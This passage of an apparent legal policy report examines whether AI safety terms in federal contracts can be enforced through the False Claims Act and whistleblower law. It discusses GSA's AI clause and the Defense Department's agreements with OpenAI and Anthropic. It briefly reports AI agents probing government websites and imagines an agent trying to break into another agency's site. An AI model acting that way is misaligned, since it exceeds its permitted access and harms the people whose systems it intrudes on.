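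The declaration can still help a relator prove scienter, since a manager who has read it cannot easily claim to have thought the agency didn't care. A declaration about a single named safety test would be more persuasive than one about all of anti-discrimination law, because it would be better evidence that someone at the agency had thought about the specific requirement. Even then, it would count for much less if the agency knowingly paid for untested models.

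### Which AI safety terms resemble cybersecurity terms?

The cybersecurity cases had three advantages: a written standard, a score the contractor had to report, and a government buyer that wanted the security controls for its own protection. AI safety terms vary widely in how many of these advantages they have.

| AI safety term | Is there a written standard? | Is there a scored self-assessment? | Does the buyer want it for itself? |
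|---|---|---|---|
| Protect defense information in an AI system | Yes, NIST SP 800-171 | Yes | Yes |
| Protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from theft | Partly, in general security standards | Not for the weights specifically | Sometimes |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | No common one with a pass mark | No | It depends on how the agency uses the model |
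| Pause a release if the model is too dangerous | No | No | Rarely, if it is waiting for the new model |

A developer that handles covered defense information already has to follow the ordinary cybersecurity clauses, and Congress has also told the defense department to write security rules for AI. But the existing clauses protect the government's information, so they do not automatically cover a commercial model's weights on a separate system, even if theft of the weights would be more dangerous than the loss of the government's files.

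The better-known AI standards do not set requirements for dangerous-capability tests. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and describes good practices without a score or a pass mark. Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but they examine how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. A developer that falsely claimed to follow either document could face a suit like the one against Illumina, but a developer could follow both and still release a model without testing whether it helps users build weapons.

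Developers' own safety frameworks are often more specific, and an agency could copy one into a contract. But each company chooses its own tests and thresholds and can usually revise them. A relator could not point to an independent standard, as Berich did, and would have to argue about what the developer's wording meant when the company sent the invoice.

The lack of a score also removes the easiest kind of proof. Suppose a developer reports that its model poses "low" biological risk and an outside laboratory later rates the risk "high". The two may have used different questions, safeguards or definitions of "low". This would usually be a scientific disagreement, whereas MORSECORP and its consultant were applying the same scoring method. A developer's claim that it ran a named test on a particular date is much easier to check, because investigators can look for the test records.

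A buyer's interest in dangerous-capability tests will vary with the product. An agency that uses a model only to summarize documents may care little whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The IBM settlement suggests that the Justice Department might pursue such a case anyway, but IBM's alleged violations concerned civil rights law that Congress had passed decades earlier. No comparable federal statute requires dangerous-capability tests.

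Cybersecurity enforcement also developed slowly. The Aerojet settlement came about seven years after the defense clause first referred to the NIST list. AI cases could move faster once there is a comparable standard, because lawyers and agencies now know how these cases work. But even the quickest of the six relators' suits took about two years to settle, and a developer can release several new models in that time.

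## Safety terms in civilian agency purchases

Civilian agencies now have a standard clause for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The General Services Administration (GSA) issued clause 552.239-7001 on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. Most of the clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", is about protecting data, but several of its duties bear on a model's safety, including a duty to tell the agency about weaker guardrails.

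A standard clause helps employees because its text is public. A safety researcher who has never seen the company's contracts can compare the clause with what the company is doing, but still has to find out whether a particular contract includes it.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, before any rulemaking. The text is essentially policy until GSA either rescinds it or makes it a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A breach of it is therefore even less certain to count as a violation of a regulation under section 4712 than a breach of an ordinary standard clause. The employee's argument will be somewhat stronger if GSA completes the rulemaking.

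### When the clause applies

According to Mondaq (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data is "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM". A chatbot subscription for an agency's caseworkers meets both conditions.

The clause is "self-deleting" in two situations, meaning it has no effect even if its text appears in the contract. One is when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, which the government neither buys nor accesses. The other is when the AI is incidental to the product, such as a writing assistant inside accounting software. The contracting officer can override either exclusion, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

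The exclusion for incidental AI could leave a gap. For example, nobody at GSA had specified the chatbot in its building maintenance program. A vendor could call such a feature incidental, so the clause may not cover the purchases in which officials thought least about safety.

### What happened to the ban on refusals

GSA's first draft, published on March 6, 2026, would have worked against many safety commitments. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes a provision under which an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The draft also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", which resembles the Pentagon's demand in its dispute with Anthropic.

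Under that draft, a developer could have broken its contract by keeping a safety promise. If its published policy said that its model would not help design pathogens, and the model refused such a request from a government scientist with a lawful reason to ask, the refusal would have breached the clause. An employee who reported the breach would have been reporting that the model was too cautious, and a relator might have argued that the refusals made the developer's invoices false.

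Vendors objected to the draft. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of its planned contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). On June 17 it published a revision that dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

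The final text does not seem to restore the ban. Mondaq's detailed comparison of the June and September versions mentions no such change. A developer can therefore probably keep its ordinary refusal policies when it sells to a civilian agency, unless the contract requires otherwise.

The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and commercial agreements, including terms of service that users accept by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer therefore cannot avoid the clause's notice duty by relying on standard terms that let it change its safeguards without notice.

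### The OMB memoranda and their materiality language

The clause is based on two sets of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies. GSA issued the March draft under the first, memorandum M-25-22, which covers AI purchases in general. The second is guidance on a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) summarizes as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

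Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reports that OMB declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment" and warns that this phrase could lead to False Claims Act liability. If the quotation is accurate, it would help a relator less than it appears to. OMB's guidance on model outputs concerns truthfulness and neutrality, so the phrase most likely refers to those principles and would be hard to apply to a missing notice about guardrails. A court would also treat the declaration as evidence of materiality, not proof, as with the anti-discrimination certification.

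The final clause also weakens the duty that the phrase probably refers to. The June draft required a model to be truthful and neutral, while the September text requires only "reasonable efforts" to make it prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A developer accused of bias could cite the change as a sign that strict neutrality mattered less to GSA than OMB's words suggest. The government could answer that the executive order is still in force.

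OMB's guidance may matter more to safety because of the paperwork it requires. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* lists documents that agencies must request from vendors of language models, including the acceptable use policy and model or system cards. If a developer gives an agency a system card that reports a test nobody ran, the developer has made a specific false statement to a buyer. A relator could build a fraudulent inducement case on that card if the developer knew the statement was false and the test mattered to the purchase.

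### Notice of weaker guardrails

The duty closest to an AI safety commitment concerns changes to a model after the agency buys it. Will reports that the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. The same deadline covers changes that make outputs more biased or less truthful, or that degrade performance.

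Suppose the invented developer's contract includes the clause. Customers complain that the model refuses harmless programming questions, so the developer loosens the filter that blocks requests for malicious code. The new filter also lets through many harmful requests, and the developer doesn't tell the agency. An engineer could report the old and new settings, test results for both, and the failure to notify the agency. The report should include that failure because the clause lets the developer loosen the filter as long as it notifies the agency.

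If the next bill says the product includes its "standard safeguards", the developer's silence about the change may make that description misleading and the invoice false. The relator must then show that the agency would have refused to pay had it known. That would not be easy, because an agency that wants to know about a change may still accept it. An email in which officials said they chose the model because of its filter would help considerably.

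Because the word "material" appears twice in this duty, the developer could also argue that its managers sincerely thought the change was too small to report. That would be hard to believe if an internal test had shown that the filter now missed ten times as many harmful requests.

Skipping a safety test does not trigger this duty, because an untested model may have guardrails as strong as the old one's. However, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a change such as replacing the language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*. The developer in the invented case would have to give this notice before its untested upgrade, but the notice rule does not require it to run a test first. The agency could use the 30 days to ask about testing, and a false answer would be much riskier for the developer than skipping the test.

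### Notice of violations and security incidents

A contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of obtaining "actual knowledge" of a material violation of the clause. This goes beyond contractors' older self-reporting duty, which does not cover ordinary breaches.

An employee's report can start the 72-hour period. If an engineer emails the compliance office proof that the company never disclosed the weaker filter, the company will have trouble claiming later that it did not know. If the company still does not disclose the filter, that would be a second breach, which the engineer could report to the contracting officer. The continued nondisclosure would also be good evidence of scienter for every later invoice.

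The 72-hour notice requirement depends on actual knowledge, a narrower test than the False Claims Act's. Managers who avoid asking about the filter may not owe the notice, but the company could still be liable under the Act for knowingly sending a false invoice.

If the developer gives notice and the agency keeps paying in full, a qui tam suit becomes weaker. But the notice allows the agency to demand a repair or suspend use of the model without waiting for a lawsuit.

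Security incidents have a separate reporting deadline of 72 hours after discovery. The contractor must report any incident that affects a language model used for the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. According to MeriTalk, the contractor must also send daily updates until it resolves the incident. An employee could report that the contractor hid a leak of agency prompts. A suit over invoices sent after such a leak would resemble the cybersecurity cases, especially if the contractor had also told the agency that its systems were secure.

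### Human oversight and government testing

MeriTalk quotes a requirement that the model give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the use it is buying. Some of the details are easier to check than this general standard. When a system takes intermediate steps, such as searching files or acting as an agent, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. The government must be able to see the summary in the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface, which must also provide an audit trail for administrators.

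If an AI agent sorts applications for disaster aid, an official who doubts a result should be able to see which files the agent searched and what it did next. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so the official may still not learn why the agent ranked one family above another.

An employee could report that the audit trail does not exist or that it omits some of the recorded steps. If the trail is missing, it is fairly plausible that the invoice is false, because the agency is paying for a product that lacks a feature the contract requires. A dispute about whether the oversight tools are good enough would be harder to win, since "commercially reasonable" leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

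The clause also lets the government run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors, and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. These terms give the government rights, so a developer does not breach them by failing to test its own model. But if the company secretly gave government testers a more cautious version than the one agency staff use, every invoice for the staff version might be misleading, and an employee would have something to report.

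Government testing could also give relators evidence of materiality that they currently lack. If agencies regularly test models and suspend those that fail, a relator can show that officials care about the results. The developer will argue that officials don't care if agencies never use their power to test and suspend models.

The testing provision also covers "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what that meant. This vagueness would make it hard for a relator to prove that a company knowingly broke the rule.

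### Government data is the strongest ground for a suit

The clause prohibits a contractor from using government data to train or improve its models unless the contract expressly authorizes it. The contractor must also keep that data logically separate from other customers' data and delete it securely when the contract ends.

An employee who finds an agency's prompts in a commercial model's training set has a better case than one who finds an undisclosed change to a filter. Investigators can look for the prompts, and the company cannot easily call their presence a difference of scientific opinion. The agency also wants the privacy protection for itself, as the Defense Department wanted its cybersecurity controls. A bill for a service that was supposed to keep the data private could be a half-truth, and the employee would have a good argument that the agency would not have paid had it known.

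These duties cover the developer's training process, but only to protect the government's data. A developer could keep every agency prompt out of its training set and still train a model that helps people build weapons.

### Developers that sell through another company

The June draft would have applied to a developer that supplied a model because of its role in the supply chain, even if another company held the government contract. The draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties would flow down to companies that might not be parties to the main contract.

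Industry objected, and Nvidia wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted that approach. The final clause requires contractors to pass its terms down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only to the extent that those subcontractors handle government data.

The flow-down duties do not cover some of the developers that know the most about a model's dangers. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the company that trained the model never receives the agency's prompts. That company would have no duties under the clause, so its employees could not report it for a breach.

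The main contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the model. But it may not know about a weaker guardrail unless the developer tells it. Without that knowledge, its invoices may be wrong but not knowingly false. The developer may be a better target for a suit under the False Claims Act if it knew of the federal requirement and gave the contractor false information.

A contractor may show that it complied by collecting written attestations from its subcontractors, and these could provide proof for a False Claims Act suit. If a developer's manager signs an attestation that the company reports all guardrail changes, knowing that it does not, the attestation could be a false record that led to a false claim. An employee who has seen both the attestation and the unreported change would be well placed to sue.

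### What the clause leaves out

Most of the clause covers the product an agency buys and the data the agency puts into it, while many safety commitments are about what happens before a release or inside the AI company.

| What the developer does | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| Materially weakens the guardrails on a model an agency uses | Yes, it must notify the agency within seven days |
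| Replaces that model with another | Yes, it must give 30 days' notice |
| Trains its next model on an agency's prompts | Yes, unless the contract expressly authorizes it |
| Loses a model's weights to hackers | Only if the incident may affect government data |
| Releases an upgrade without a dangerous-capability test | No rule requires the test |
| Lets its own staff use an untested model | No |
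| Breaks a promise in its published safety framework | Only if the same act breaks a duty in the clause |

To turn a published safety framework into a contract duty, an agency would have to add a requirement to follow the framework, or a named test like the invented agency's, alongside the GSA clause. Receiving a copy of the framework does not create that duty.

### Would the clause reach OpenAI's agents?

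In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company paused training of its latest models. The clause was not yet in effect, but the episode is a useful test of what the clause would cover in a similar incident now.

The pause suggests that the agents were running inside OpenAI's own training or testing systems. If so, the clause would probably not cover them, even if OpenAI also sold a chatbot to an agency under a contract that contains it. The agents would not be the product the agency bought, and the duty to report incidents covers only a language model used to perform the contract.

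This would be true even if the agent probed a government website. According to Mondaq, the clause's term "Government Data" covers data submitted to the model "by or on behalf of" the government and the outputs the model produces. When an agent visits an agency's website on its own initiative, the agency has not submitted data to it.

OpenAI might learn from such an episode that the chatbot it sells has the same tendency. Even then, the seven-day notice would probably not apply, because the duty covers changes that weaken a model's constraints, not weaknesses that were there from the start.

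The answer would be different if an agency were using the agent under a contract. Suppose the agency uses it to collect public permit records, and the agent tries to break into another agency's site. The audit trail should then include the steps the system recorded, and the company might have to report an incident if the agent's behavior put the purchasing agency's data at risk. An employee could report a missing trail or a concealed incident, either of which could make an invoice false. Computer crime law would still address the attempted break-in more directly than the clause does.

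Even without the clause, section 4712's danger category might give some protection to an OpenAI employee who reported the original probing to a law enforcement official. The employee would have to show that the probing posed a substantial and specific danger, which would be easier if the site controlled emergency services than if it published press releases. A qui tam suit would be much weaker, because the probing by itself would not make any invoice false.

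### How far the clause had spread by December 2026

The clause applies to GSA solicitations issued on or after October 19 and to the resulting contracts. It applies to existing contracts only if a contracting officer adds it.

Many vendors sell to agencies through the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts whose terms GSA has already negotiated. To change these contracts, GSA "refreshes" the solicitation that new vendors answer and sends existing vendors a mass modification to accept. Wiley reported in October that GSA intended to include the AI clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6. On November 17, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described this as a plan, so it is unclear whether GSA met that date.

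The clause would not have bound existing vendors immediately in any case. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written when GSA expected to use an earlier refresh, said that vendors would have 60 days to accept the modification. Those who declined would risk losing their contracts, because GSA can choose not to extend them. If GSA had sent the modification on November 6 with the same deadline, vendors would have had until January 5, 2027, to accept it.

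Few invoices are therefore likely to fall under the clause in December 2026, and an employee cannot assume that it applies just because the company sells to civilian agencies. Some of the contracts that include it may be for licenses sold at a nominal price, which would leave a relator little money to recover even after a clear breach.

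## Safety terms in defense agreements

The GSA clause is public, but the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, negotiates its own agreements with AI developers and releases little of the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from excerpts that OpenAI published and from the court record of Anthropic's lawsuits against the department.

The best-known safety terms in these agreements limit the department's use of a model for surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the department breaks these limits, the developer has still delivered what it billed for, so its invoice is not a false claim. An employee who wants to sue under the False Claims Act needs a term that binds the developer.

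### The 2025 awards

In July 2025 Anthropic received one of the department's four awards of up to $200 million to AI developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's award as a two-year agreement to bring AI into work across the department. The department often buys prototypes through other transaction agreements, which leave safety terms to negotiation. It is unsettled whether section 4701 protects employees when such an agreement is the only basis for coverage.

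A developer's safety terms may also appear in another company's contract. Since March 2025 the department had been using other companies' platforms to access Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. Those companies had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

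A developer that lies about its testing can face a False Claims Act suit even if its agreement has no safety terms. Under a prototype agreement, payment may depend on reaching milestones, and the developer reports its progress toward them. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that contractors risk such suits if they overstate a model's accuracy or imply that they validated it in conditions where they did not. An employee who knows that a progress report describes a test nobody ran could have a good case, particularly if the report triggered a payment.

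### The "any lawful use" direction

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memorandum that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to the text in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A law firm wrote on LexBlog that the language was "not yet publicly released", so its exact effect on developers is hard to judge.

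A term of this kind stops a developer from limiting how the department uses a model. The department can still require the developer to test the model, protect its weights and report incidents, because none of these requirements prevents the department from using the model for any lawful purpose. A safeguard that changes what the model will do can conflict with the term, because refusing a lawful request might breach the contract, as it would have under GSA's first draft.

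Hegseth's direction also gives developers an argument against materiality. If a relator claimed that the department would have refused to pay for a model with weakened guardrails, the developer could answer that the secretary had publicly asked for fewer restrictions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

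Unlike a limit on surveillance, a clause against unapproved model changes would bind the developer. If a developer replaced an approved model with a cheaper one and kept billing for the first, an engineer could report the switch, and the invoices might be false. But the same clause could delay a safety fix. A developer that discovers its model will help with a cyberattack might need official approval before tightening the filter, and an employee who made the fix without it would put the company in breach.

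The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing of AI systems, which would help a relator show that the department cares about test results. It does not require developers to do the testing.

### What OpenAI published

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work, and it published parts of the agreement the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

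The contract language is narrower than that. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". The ban on letting the system direct weapons by itself applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the ban does not apply. The limit on high-stakes decisions works the same way.

On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The department accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quotes does not include that assurance.

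OpenAI argues that its limits will survive a change in the law because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, by its January 2023 date, but the phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" are undated. The June memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. If an update relaxed the rules on human control, the department could argue that the contract's limit had relaxed too. OpenAI could reply that the dated citation shows which version the parties meant.

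| Provision | Whom it appears to bind | What an OpenAI employee could report |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on domestic surveillance | The department | Officials using the system for illegal surveillance |
| Limits on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | The department | Use that violates a law or regulation, or creates a specific danger to the public |
| Testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment | Probably the department, though the text does not say who tests | Faked results, if OpenAI does any of the testing |
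| Cloud-only deployment | Unclear | Installation elsewhere, if the agreement forbids it |
| Safety stack | Probably nobody, because OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | A false statement to the department about what the safeguards do |
| Cleared staff | Possibly OpenAI | Bills for staff who never did the work |

### Duties OpenAI owes or choices it keeps

OpenAI relies most on the last three provisions in the table when it argues that its red lines are enforceable. These provisions appear in the company's description of the deal, but not in the contract language it quotes.

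The safety stack is the set of safeguards that OpenAI runs around the model, including classifiers that detect forbidden requests. OpenAI says it will "retain full discretion" over the stack, so an official cannot order the company to switch the safeguards off. But OpenAI can probably also weaken them without breaching the agreement. An engineer who reported a weaker classifier would then need grounds other than a breach, such as a specific danger to the public or a false statement to the department.

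In a cloud-only deployment, the model runs in data centers and not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI says this is why the cloud deployment covered by its contract could not power fully autonomous weapons. The cloud-only term seems to describe what the department bought. If OpenAI later wanted to put a model on a drone, the two sides could sign another agreement without breaching the first. The term would impose a duty on OpenAI only if the agreement also prohibited it from supplying the model in other ways.

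The promise to provide cleared staff is the most likely of the three to be a contractual duty, because engineers who help a customer are part of a service. If the agreement sets a price for their time, and OpenAI bills for engineers who never received clearance or never started work, its claim for payment is factually false. The promise to keep safety researchers "in the loop" would be harder to enforce, because OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers will be involved, what they will see, or whether they can stop anything.

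OpenAI's arrangement gives its employees a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic's did. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude Gov, so its staff had little way of knowing whether anyone broke the usage policy. OpenAI says its setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. For example, a researcher reviewing classifier alerts might find that an official had been using the model to track an American journalist.

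The text of Section 4701 does not require the wrongdoing to be the contractor's own, so the researcher could argue that it protects a report to the department's inspector general about an official's illegal surveillance under the contract. This argument is stronger because OpenAI's limits mostly follow existing law, so a breach of them will often break the law too. The ban on tracking people with purchased data may go further than the law, so a report about that alone might describe only a breach of contract. The exceptions for intelligence work and classified information also apply, and in a classified system they may cover most of what the researcher sees.

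A qui tam suit would not help with that kind of misuse, because a relator sues on the government's behalf, not against it. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the department violated the terms, but an employee cannot make the company do so.

The False Claims Act becomes relevant if OpenAI deceives the department. Suppose an official asks whether the classifiers are running, and a manager says yes although engineers switched them off a month ago to cut costs. If OpenAI then bills for a service that includes them, the invoice could be misleading. The company would probably argue that the department never wanted the restrictions. A relator could cite the official's question as evidence that someone at the department cared whether the classifiers were running.

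### The term Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the department began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

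Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said he was not questioning the department's expertise in running its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

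The department mainly argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

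On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

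The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he made formal designations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Michael was still negotiating the following morning, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

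### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government had based its case largely on the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, but it dropped that argument during the lawsuit. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before acting. She noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

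The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 is broader than section 3252. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that the company's motive does not matter.

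According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Katsas found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

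The two courts drew very different conclusions from some of the same evidence. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem, and that nothing showed the agency was dissatisfied. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court treated refusals at one agency as support for the designation.

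The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for what it said, while Katsas concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that such requests usually fail, but it thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

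A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other contractors may also have to stop using them in defense work. According to Mondaq, where an exclusion order applies, contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" before representing that they will not use the excluded products to perform a contract. A contractor that falsely denied using Claude could face a False Claims Act suit. The Act could thus help enforce the exclusion of a company that had insisted on keeping safety terms. However, Steptoe noted on October 19 that the department had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

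### A developer's power to keep its terms

A developer can refuse to sign, and both courts accepted that the department can then buy elsewhere. The developer's bargaining power therefore depends on how much the department wants its model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that refuses can also lose its sales to other defense contractors, which may be worth far more than the original agreement.

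OpenAI kept some safety terms by accepting "all lawful purposes" and adding limits that mostly follow existing rules, and it kept control of its own safeguards. The company says this protects its red lines better than Anthropic's earlier contract did, and it certainly has more technical control. But that control could count against OpenAI if its relations with the department worsened. The court found that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov even though Anthropic could not change the model after delivering it. OpenAI runs and updates its classifiers while the department is using the system. That would seem to be at least as much of a supply chain risk under the majority's reading of section 4713, although the department would have to explain why it had agreed to the arrangement.

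The dispute concerned terms that bind the customer. If Anthropic had kept both of its restrictions, an employee still could not have used the False Claims Act to enforce them against the department. It is less clear how the department would respond if a developer offered to take on duties itself, such as running a named test before each upgrade. Such an offer would not limit any lawful use and would fit the June memorandum's call for rigorous testing. The department might still object if the developer wanted to withhold any model that failed the test.

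### Security rules Congress has ordered

Congress has ordered one set of duties that would clearly fall on developers. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) explains that the framework must address risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The framework must also focus on highly capable systems and draw on NIST's security standards. The department then has to amend its procurement rules to make contractors follow it.

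The framework will cover model weights and source code as well as the finished system. This could fill one of the gaps between AI and cybersecurity enforcement, since the existing defense clauses may not cover a commercial model's weights. If the department buys a commercial model, the new rules might require the developer to protect every copy of its weights, including those on servers used by ordinary customers. A developer could argue that the rules cover only the copy it supplied to the department. Which reading is correct will probably depend on the wording of the final clause.

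Congress also wants the framework to extend existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and its outside audits. If the department adds a scored assessment for AI, a relator could compare the score a developer reported with what its engineers knew, as Berich did at MORSECORP.

None of this is likely to happen soon. The framework was not final in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. The same article notes that the certification program also began with a defense authorization act, the one for fiscal year 2020. The department did not complete that program until the fall of 2025. In July 2026 the department's chief information officer suspended the move to the program's second phase, according to a Department of War procurement memorandum (2026). The suspension delays the system that Congress wanted the AI rules to build on, but it does not repeal section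 1513.

Even the final framework will deal with security, so it is unlikely to require dangerous-capability tests.

Congress may go further in the act for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved a version on June 4, 2026, that would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the department's large AI suppliers. A reporting duty on suppliers would help employees, because it is usually easier to prove that a company hid an incident than to prove that its safeguards were inadequate. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*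 was still urging lawmakers to add stronger protections to the 2027 act.

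## Testing agreements and unpaid accords with government

The agreements that deal most directly with dangerous capabilities are not purchases. At least five developers let a small federal office test their models before release, and in September 2026 six companies promised President Trump that they would adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors. Nobody has announced any federal payment to developers under either arrangement, so the False Claims Act mostly doesn't apply to either.

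### Who has agreed to testing

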